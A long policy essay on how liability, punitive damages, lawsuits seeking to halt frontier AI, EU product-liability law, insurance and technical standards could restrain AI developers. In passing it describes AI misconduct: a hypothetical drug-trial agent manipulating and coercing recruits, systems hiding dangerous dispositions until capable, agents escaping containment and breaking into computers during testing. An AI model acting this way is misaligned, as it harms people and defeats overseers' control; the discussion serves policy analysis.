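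Character.AI's bankruptcy shows the risk to injury claims when a developer is financially weak. The company filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising or selling an insolvent business, on 12 October 2026, with debts of more than $50 million and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It mainly blamed the cost of developing its product, but Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that also mentions "potential litigation related liabilities". Secured lenders are usually paid before people with injury claims. Bankruptcy courts can also let a buyer take the assets without most of the old debts, so a product can stay in use after the company that owed compensation for it has gone. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) covered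 the sale of substantially all its assets. These included the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, and 42 attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

Insurance can increase the amount victims can collect, but only up to a limit. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which a group of nonprofits filed that month.

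### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Some accidents are small enough for a court to handle but show that the same system could easily have done something far worse. In such cases, the developer would pay for the harm and also, through punitive damages, for the uninsurable risk it took. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. The injured participants could claim ordinary damages. Punitive damages would be added because the incident showed that the company had released a system willing to deceive and coerce people. A more capable system might have hidden that willingness until it could do much more damage.

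In the example above, the company does not bear $980 million of the expected cost of the catastrophe. The accident has a 1% chance of happening, so the punitive award would have to be $980 million divided by 0.01, or $98 billion. If the company expected such an award, its expected payments would rise from $30 million to $1.01 billion, equal to the whole expected harm. The extra testing would then save the company $505 million and cost $300 million, so the company would pay for it.

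A company worth $50 billion could not pay that award. If either event bankrupted it, its expected payments would be about $505 million, half of the harm it risks. Testing would reduce those payments by roughly $250 million, which is still less than the testing would cost. The effect of punitive damages also depends on how often near misses occur. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum anyone could insure, but with only ten, they are unlikely to deter the worst risks. This example assumes 100, which is enough to make testing worthwhile for the $200 billion company but not for the $50 billion one.

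American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In his 2024 law paper on catastrophic AI risk, Weil proposed allowing punitive damages without malice or recklessness, treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, and requiring developers to carry insurance that increases with the risk. Courts could make the first two changes themselves, but compulsory insurance would require legislation.

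Punitive awards this large may be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the award in the example is 98 times the ordinary damages. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. If the limit were nine times, the company would expect to pay about $120 million in total, or 12% of the expected harm. The Court has at times compared an award with the harm that was likely to occur as well as the harm that did, which may allow larger awards. Legislators could create a separate civil penalty for catastrophic risk, but the remedy would then depend on legislation.

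A court would also have to estimate the risk. If the true chance of catastrophe were 0.001% rather than 0.01%, the correct award would be $9.8 billion, and there are no past cases to show which probability is right. Weil accepts that courts need better methods and asks safety researchers to develop them. Regulators deciding whether to license the same agent would face much the same uncertainty, so the problem is not unique to liability. But a jury, which sees one case with an injured plaintiff in front of it, is probably worse at estimating tiny probabilities than an expert agency with time to compare many systems.

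Weil answers the worry about innovation by saying that liability would slow development only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow. This is right if developers can charge for most of the good their systems do, but they often can't. A company that collects a tenth of the benefit of a medical discovery but pays for all the harm would hold back some releases that are worth having. Companies in a race, however, may expect such large gains from winning that even full liability does not slow them, and Weil concedes that winner-take-all races can distort the market.

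I find the lack of warnings the most damaging objection.

A system that behaves well until it can do serious damage produces no near misses, so nobody can sue over the agents that most need restraining. Weil says that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs. The prospect of an enormous award would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses or pay victims to keep quiet, so the remedy needs to be combined with compulsory incident reporting.

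### Suing to stop development

Courts award damages after harm, but they can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court for an injunction to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

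They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets plaintiffs use breaches of other laws as the basis of a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- building AI that matches human intelligence in general, or far exceeds it (superintelligence);
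- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning interference with public health or people's use of their property. Much of their evidence is executives' own warnings about the technology.

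The nonprofits must first show that they can sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, and the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Winning on the merits will be harder. No statute prohibits building superintelligence, and the break-ins that have already happened may justify an order about containment more easily than an order to stop all development. California judges can also decline to apply this law when it would require them to decide complex policy questions that belong to the legislature. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

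State officials have brought narrower cases that may go further. The California Attorney General's Office announced a suit against OpenAI on 15 November (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), under public nuisance law and the same competition law. The attorney general does not have to prove a loss of money or property and can seek civil penalties. The complaint focuses on how OpenAI tested its models and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge could order better containment and monitoring without deciding whether frontier AI should exist.

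In September, Florida's attorney general had asked for more: a temporary order to stop OpenAI building new models without independent safeguards, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it is unclear how much the lawsuit influenced that decision. In October, eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, filed separate suits over ChatGPT's effects on users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of them also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. These cases need no new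 law, but unlike the nonprofits' case, they depend on attorneys general to keep pursuing them, and a successor could settle for little or drop them.

Lawsuits can also discourage caution. In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a good motive is a weak defence. Companies that want to pause together may therefore need legal protection.

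### The European directives

The European Union has legislated some of what American plaintiffs are asking judges to do. Its Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

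The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

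However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves. Hugging Face could not have claimed, because it is a company and the main model involved was never on the market. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence.

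A directive takes effect through national laws. Member states had to pass theirs by the same 9 December date, and some are late. Until a country passes its law, its courts have to apply the older product law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. A claimant generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company. A parliament can therefore delay the new rights by passing its law late, without voting against them.

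A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the missing losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume in some circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Companies as well as individuals could have relied on these rules when claiming for any loss that national law recognised. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. In 2026, supporters pressed for its revival. The Commission could withdraw the proposal alone because it was not yet law, whereas repealing the Product Liability Directive would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

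### How liability is switched off

Legislators can shield an entire industry from most liability. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American cities and victims of shootings sued gun makers. Congress responded in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits over crimes committed with guns and required courts to dismiss cases already under way. The act has exceptions, and families of children killed at Sandy Hook school used one for breaches of marketing law to obtain a $73 million settlement in 2022. Congress capped liability for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes payment to victims quicker but gives operators little financial reason to worry about harm above the limit.

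AI companies could get similar protection in return for modest duties. AI Frontiers describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers that followed third-party standards. Legal protection for following a named standard or procedure is called a safe harbour, and it is only as good as the standard. Drafters who have to offer one could limit it to negligence claims, exclude companies that hid what they knew, and make it expire unless legislators renew it.

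A federal statute can preempt state tort claims without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law displacing state "requirements" for medical devices also displaced the duties that state courts enforce in tort cases. A patient therefore could not sue over the design of a device that federal regulators had approved. A federal AI law with the same wording might have the same effect. The usual protection is a savings clause, which states that the law leaves tort claims intact, but the Court has sometimes found claims preempted despite one.

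Developers can shift losses to their customers by contract, without any help from government. A developer's terms may cap what a customer can recover at the fees it paid, send disputes to private arbitration, prohibit group claims, and require a business customer to cover the developer's losses if someone else sues. Strangers harmed by the agent can still sue the developer, because these terms do not bind them. But if the customer has to reimburse the developer, the loss ends up with a company that did not train the model and may know little about its faults. Large customers can refuse such terms, but small ones usually have to accept them.

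Private settlements weaken liability less visibly. Because Garcia's case settled, it gave other families no appeals court ruling on chatbots to rely on, and the public did not see the evidence a trial would have produced. Each victim has good reason to settle, because a settlement guarantees money that a trial might not bring. Legislatures can forbid secrecy about safety hazards while letting the amount stay confidential, and some states already restrict settlements that hide public dangers.

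Finally, courts are slow. The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a developer may replace its models several times a year. If a company discounts future costs at 15% a year, a $100 million judgment six years away is equivalent to paying about $43 million today, unless the court adds interest. The executives who approved the release may have sold their shares by then.

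## Insurance: when cover and premiums restrain companies

Companies pay for insurance every year, whereas a court judgment may come six years after a release. A liability insurer promises to pay claims against a company in return for a premium, so it has to judge the risk before anything has gone wrong. An insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money, regardless of who is in office.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because people take less trouble to prevent losses that someone else will pay for. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer restrains its customers only if its checks and prices outweigh that effect.

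### How an insurer can act as a regulator

Suppose a payroll company wants cover for an AI agent that pays the staff of its business clients.

1. The insurer assesses the risk. It finds out which accounts the agent can reach, who supervises it and how often it pays the wrong person in tests.
2. It sets conditions, such as a human check on every payment above $10,000, and refuses to cover companies that won't accept them.
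3. It works out a premium from the losses it expects, plus its costs and profit. It normally leaves the company to pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible, so that the company still has something to lose.
4. The agent sends $2 million to a fraudster and the clients demand their money back. The insurer investigates, then pays unless it finds that the company broke a condition, for instance by switching off the human checks.
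5. The insurer learns from the claim. If the fraudster got past a working human check, it may require a better one from every customer at the next renewal.

Fire insurers have worked this way for more than a century. In 1896 fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which drafts safety codes, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). State and local governments nearly always adopt such codes, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them and use those grades to set premiums.

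### When safeguards reduce the bill

Whether insurance restrains a company depends on step 3. For example, a company might face expected losses of $100 million a year, which safeguards costing $20 million a year would cut to $60 million. In this simplified example, the insurer covers every loss and adds nothing to the premium for its own costs.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without safeguards | Yearly cost with safeguards | Do the safeguards pay? |
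|---|---|---|---|
| Insured, premium follows risk | $100 million | $60 million + $20 million = $80 million | Yes |
| Insured, premium is 1% of $10 billion revenue | $100 million | $100 million + $20 million = $120 million | No |
| Uninsured, company can pay every claim | $100 million | $60 million + $20 million = $80 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, company can pay only 30% of its losses | $30 million | $18 million + $20 million = $38 million | No |

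If the company can pay its own claims, insurance priced by revenue is worse than no insurance. Liability alone would have led the company to buy the safeguards, but the cover removes that incentive because the insurer would collect the whole $40 million benefit of the safeguards.

Real premiums usually respond to risk a little. Suppose the premium falls by a share r of any fall in expected losses. The safeguards then save the company r × $40 million, so it buys them only when r is above one half. The company would also buy them if it had to bear more than half of every loss itself, even if the premium never changed.

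A company in the last row expects to pay $30 million if it stays uninsured, so it will not choose to spend $100 million on full cover. If a law required it to buy cover priced by risk, the safeguards would become worth buying. Insurance can therefore do more than liability to restrain companies that could not pay their victims, but these companies are the least likely to want it because they have the most to gain from staying uninsured.

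### Which conditions frontier AI meets

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes insurers' potential to reduce harm from the conditions they need to achieve it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, but the company did not fund the research.

Insurance has potential to restrain companies where something already makes them too careless, and frontier AI has several such problems. Developers could not pay for a catastrophe, and they are racing for market share. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and much of the benefit goes to rivals. An AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation, so no single developer has enough reason to prevent it. Trout also expects young, venture-backed companies to be overconfident. Insurers can add less for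 small risks and ordinary product faults, where companies that sell bad products already lose customers.

Whether insurance restrains a company depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, which should make close inspection affordable, but most of the other conditions are missing. Insurers have little history of losses to learn from, few have staff who could judge a frontier developer's safety work, and an insurer that inspects thoroughly may lose the customer to a less thorough competitor.

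Trout would therefore have one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover the few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. An insurer covering every developer would benefit from safety research that each developer alone would underfund, and would have no competitor offering easier terms. Trout does not expect this to happen unless the law requires developers to buy such cover. The requirement would also have to rule out pure captives, which insure only the company that owns them. A captive leaves the loss within the same corporate group, with no outsider deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

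### What insurers have done so far

Much of the American insurance industry uses standard policy wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. For January 2026 Verisk issued three optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the standard cover that businesses buy against claims for injury and damage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

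- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

These forms matter less for agents than they might seem to, because if an agent empties a client's bank account, the business responsible would normally claim on its cyber or professional liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance, which removes cover for claims over almost any use or development of AI.

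Uptake of AI exclusions is growing from a low base. In July 2026, someone who helped write the Verisk forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A month later, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. No state-licensed insurer offered a policy on approved terms (an admitted product) to replace the lost cover. In September, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) put the number of policies with the exclusion in the thousands. That is a small share of America's millions of insured businesses, but many more insurers have prepared to follow. CSIS counts more than 60 that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved over 80%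 of such requests.

Most policies still do not mention AI, so they may pay for harm it causes because nobody thought to exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that claims under such wording could end in disputes. Silent cover also restrains companies less than any other insurance arrangement, because the insurer carries the risk without having assessed it, priced it or attached a condition. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, think that the great majority of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. In the surveys they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five said it had mature governance for autonomous agents.

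A few insurers now cover AI explicitly. CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after evaluating the tool. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. These insurers come closer to acting as private regulators, but CSIS found that such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants insurers to avoid broad exclusions, which he said could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

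### Anthropic's warning to investors

Frontier developers already need more cover than the insurance market offers. Estimates of OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks differ, but in October 2025 Semafor put the upper end at $300 million. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, which arose from its use of books, not from an accident. Some AI companies have considered "self-insuring", which EconoFact describes as setting aside investors' money for claims. Like using a captive insurer, this leaves no outside insurer to impose conditions.

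On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. The company told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted by Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). This first version already contained the warning about catastrophes that Anthropic repeated in November, and it mentioned a lack of both expertise and capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

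Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings because investors can sue over a serious one they left out, so the statement is not a measurement. But it is consistent with the small amounts of cover on sale. The statement refers to expertise as well as capacity, and both matter. An insurer short of money could share a risk with others, but one that does not understand the risk cannot set useful conditions at any price.

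Sellers also found that Anthropic had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit. Developers, who have little insurance, may therefore end up bearing some of the losses that they can shift to customers by contract.

### Does an exclusion restrain a company?

CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. In its best example, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance in 2012 for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly every major oil port required that insurance, so most of the world's tankers could no longer deliver Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

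The tankers stopped because ports turned away uninsured ships. Nobody in the United States has to show an insurance certificate before releasing an AI model, and a business that deploys an agent needs one only if a customer, lender or landlord asks for it. Many businesses may also not know that they have lost cover, in which case they cannot respond to the exclusion. Rosanes warns of gaps that the companies' own brokers have not identified.

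An exclusion has mixed effects even when the company notices it. Suppose a deployer with $3 million in assets has an agent that causes $10 million of harm. If a $10 million policy covers the harm, the victims are fully compensated and the owners lose little beyond a higher premium. If the policy excludes it, the owners lose their $3 million, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful, but the victims go without the other $7 million. The exclusion also applies equally to careful and reckless deployers, so it may discourage the use of agents in general without making any particular agent safer.

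The exclusions probably have little effect on frontier developers, because they already pay large claims themselves. They would restrain developers mainly through lost sales, if enough business customers decided they could not use agents without insurance. Where insurers offer cover on conditions, those customers have a reason to demand evidence about the model, which gives developers a reason to produce it.

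Insurers can exclude AI from their policies without politicians' support, though in most states a regulator must approve the wording. They can also drop an exclusion when a competitor offers a policy without one.

### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have spent more than two decades trying to price fast-changing cyber risks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude that insurers did little to reduce those risks, and expect AI to be at least as hard.

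Cyber insurers lacked data from the start. State laws made companies report breaches of personal data, so insurers began with policies for those. Companies mostly kept other attacks secret to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods, which made past claims a poor guide to future losses. Insurers failed to foresee the surge in 2019 and 2020 of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Many AI incidents are just as easy to hide, and a victim may never learn that AI was involved.

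Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones because they relied on long questionnaires, which miss how a company has set up its protections. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, but Travelers alleged that the check protected only the firewall and not the server that attackers had entered. Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers mostly set premiums by revenue or industry, as in the second row of the table above. More thorough inspections would have annoyed customers, who could go elsewhere.

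Insurers did not know which safeguards worked, either. Their claims files often did not record what protections a victim had in place, partly because the lawyers insurers supplied did not want written findings that a plaintiff could use. Helping customers limit their liability made it harder for insurers to learn how to prevent the next attack.

Finally, a single failure could harm thousands of customers at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day, with no attacker involved. An insurer can pay its claims in an ordinary year because only a few customers claim at the same time, but it cannot rely on this when they all use the same software. AI is similarly concentrated, with more than 80% of deployments depending on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues.

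CSIS reads the same history more favourably, arguing that Congress passed only narrow cybersecurity laws while insurers' requirements shaped what companies did. But it concedes that the market matured without a good way to verify those requirements. Competition also weakened the discipline insurers imposed after the ransomware surge, and cyber premiums were falling again by 2023.

Trout and colleagues accept that waiting for claims data will fail, since the length of task that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They want insurers to test agents directly and use the scores to set prices. An underwriter can run a copy of an agent through thousands of simulated jobs, which is an advantage over cyber insurance, where insurers cannot stage thousands of break-ins at a customer's office. Testing works only if the agent behaves in use as it does in the tests, and if someone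 repeats the tests when the developer changes the model. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to share incident data and develop common standards, and think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers do so. For now, though, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at a model provider, which would keep insurers solvent but leave the correlated losses uninsured.

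Trout's plan for a single catastrophe insurer would avoid some of the faults of cyber insurance. With only a handful of customers, the insurer could send engineers to inspect them instead of relying on questionnaires, and with no competitors, it could refuse to cover a developer. No one has tried this for AI. For the much larger number of businesses that deploy agents, the record of cyber insurance looks like the better guide, at least until insurers can verify what customers tell them. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with compulsory reporting, as in California's SB 53, so that insurers and governments can learn from the reports. However, SB 53 itself would miss events like the Hugging Face breach.

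### Covering the largest losses

Ordinary insurance policies will not pay for a catastrophe, so most proposals rely on other sources of money. They differ in how much they depend on the government.

| Design | Who pays | What could make developers more careful | Political will it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, from money already set aside | Riskier developers pay more interest | None |
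| Voluntary mutual | The member developers | Members inspect one another | None, unless antitrust law gets in the way |
| Compulsory cover | Insurers, up to the required amount | A developer that no insurer accepts cannot lawfully release | A statute, enforcement and periodic increases |
| Nuclear-style pool | All operators, up to a limit | Each pays for the others' accidents | A statute, and further legislation if losses exceed the limit |
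| State backstop | Taxpayers, at least at first | Little, unless the state charges by risk | A statute, renewals and a decision to pay |

A catastrophe bond works like a loan that the borrower keeps if a specified disaster happens. Suppose investors put $500 million into a trust for three years and receive $40 million a year on top of normal interest. If the disaster happens, the money goes to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the money is set aside from the start, payment doesn't depend on the payer staying solvent. Investors might accept less interest if they saw good evidence of safety, which would reward the developer for producing it.

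Catastrophe bonds raise little money compared with the harm an AI catastrophe could cause. The whole market, which mostly covers storms and earthquakes, passed $50 billion in 2025, and the first cyber bond, which Beazley arranged in 2023, raised $45 million. Investors can check a hurricane's wind speed, but there is no agreed measurement of an AI catastrophe that could trigger payment. A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe anyway also has little reason to arrange a bond or join a mutual unless its customers or investors insist.

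Compulsory insurance solves that problem. Massachusetts began requiring car insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. If releasing an AI agent without insurance were illegal, insurers could block one they thought unsafe by refusing to cover it, even if the regulator did nothing. Trout favours a narrow requirement for substantial cover against catastrophic risk over a broad requirement for limited cover, which companies could meet cheaply.

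A law that requires insurance can weaken without being repealed. Federal rules from the 1980s required trucking companies to carry $750,000 of liability cover for ordinary freight. Forty years later, officials had not raised the figure, and inflation had removed about two-thirds of its value. Legislators may also step in when insurers refuse to provide cover. Florida set up a state-backed insurer for homeowners whom private companies would not cover. If AI companies could not get insurance, they would probably ask for something similar.

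The Price-Anderson Act makes American nuclear operators share the cost of a large accident. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if claims and legal costs require it. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers provide about $16 billion. But operators need pay only about $25 million per reactor in any year, so the full amount could take more than six years to arrive. If damages exceed the limit, Congress has to decide what else to do. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, roughly four times what the American scheme would provide.

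Because each operator may have to pay for another's accident, the pool gives the industry a reason to police its worst members. Nuclear operators also own a mutual that insures their plants against damage, and it has linked premiums to safety ratings from the industry's own inspectors. A pool of AI developers would be less secure. If six developers each promised $10 billion, the total would cover only 0.6% of the harm from the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier liability example. A disaster at one developer could also wreck the others' share prices just when they had to pay, whereas nuclear operators mostly have steadier income from selling electricity.

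The Price-Anderson Act has lasted since 1957, and in 2024 Congress extended it to the end of 2065. Its design helps it last, because if it expired, reactors already licensed would stay in the scheme and only new ones would lose access. That durability required a cap on liability, which the industry has strong reason to defend.

State backstops depend most on politicians. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal scheme for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. It is more concerned with speeding up the adoption of AI than with slowing doubtful releases, and a backstop would help adoption by making cover easier to sell. Trout and colleagues give another reason for a backstop, which is that it could limit the panic if insurers suddenly withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and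 colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and a similar withdrawal. But a company that expects a public rescue has less reason to prevent the disaster, a problem Trout calls charity hazard.

Congress responded to the 2001 withdrawal with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares the largest insured losses. The programme was temporary, and Congress let it lapse for twelve days in January 2015 before renewing it. It also pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an event as terrorism, and no secretary certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. If an AI backstop used the same wording, a government that had lost interest could decide after the harm that no AI catastrophe had occurred.

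## Technical standards and independent audits

Insurers need a written account of what care involves to tell careful developers from careless ones, and juries need one to decide negligence claims. Technical standards can provide this account. They set requirements for a product or process, or describe how to test whether something meets them. Committees of engineers, officials and consultants draft many standards at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance that often serves the same purpose. Private companies can also write their own standards. The industry concerned usually supplies many of the drafters, because its engineers know the technology and their employers can pay them to attend years of meetings.

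An audit is a check by outsiders on whether a company meets a standard. If it does, they may issue a certificate.

### How a voluntary text becomes binding

Companies can legally ignore most standards. A standard starts to bind when someone with power over the company uses it to make a decision.

| Route | How it binds | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | A plaintiff shows that the developer skipped a precaution in the standard | A statute that bars the claim |
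| Contract | A customer demands compliance and can cancel or sue | The customer drops the clause |
| Insurance | An insurer refuses cover, or refuses to pay a claim | A competitor offers cover without the condition |
| Safe harbour | A company that follows the standard gets legal protection | Repeal of the protection, or of the liability that made it valuable |
| EU law | Regulators presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the law | The European Commission withdraws its recognition, or legislators delay the legal duty |

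American courts generally treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. An appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tug companies supplied radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A plaintiff can therefore argue that a standard demanded too little, but the case is much easier to make if the developer fell below the standard.

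A safe harbour has the opposite effect, because following the standard then limits what a company can owe. Since January 2026, for example, Texas has protected a company that finds its own breach of the state's AI law through an internal review, if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or similar guidance.

Regulators of other industries can also give force to a standard. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates America's national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI agents, with sections on testing, audit and suppliers (OCC, 2026). Banks that want to satisfy their examiners will probably pass those demands on to developers.

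Once someone has written a standard worth relying on, it is fairly durable. A contract that names a particular version stays in force after the agency behind the standard loses interest, and a judge can still consider a standard that its publisher has withdrawn.

### What the standards for agents require

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is the best-known American text and is voluntary. In its strongest passage, it recommends that companies stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already happening. However, each company decides how much risk it will tolerate, so one with a high tolerance can follow the framework and still release the system. Most of the rest covers what to document, such as who is responsible, the system's limits and how staff measured them.

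NIST is revising the framework, and the White House can influence the result. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Antipov (2026) reports in *Трамп закрепил сверхинтеллект указом* that a presidential order later required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". These changes affect vocabulary and emphasis more than safety, but they show that a president can have NIST's texts rewritten without asking Congress.

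NIST began its work on agents mainly to get people to use them. In February 2026, it promised industry-led standards and research on agents' security and identity in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Identity matters for restraint because investigators have to establish which agent did something and who authorised it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is part of a NIST series on that problem.

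The most useful federal text came after the summer's break-ins. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices covering training and evaluation, which California's reporting law largely misses. It advises developers to give agents only the access they need, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently. After an incident, it advises them to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. A developer that let an evaluation continue after an alarm, as OpenAI did in June, might now have to explain to a jury why it ignored published federal advice.

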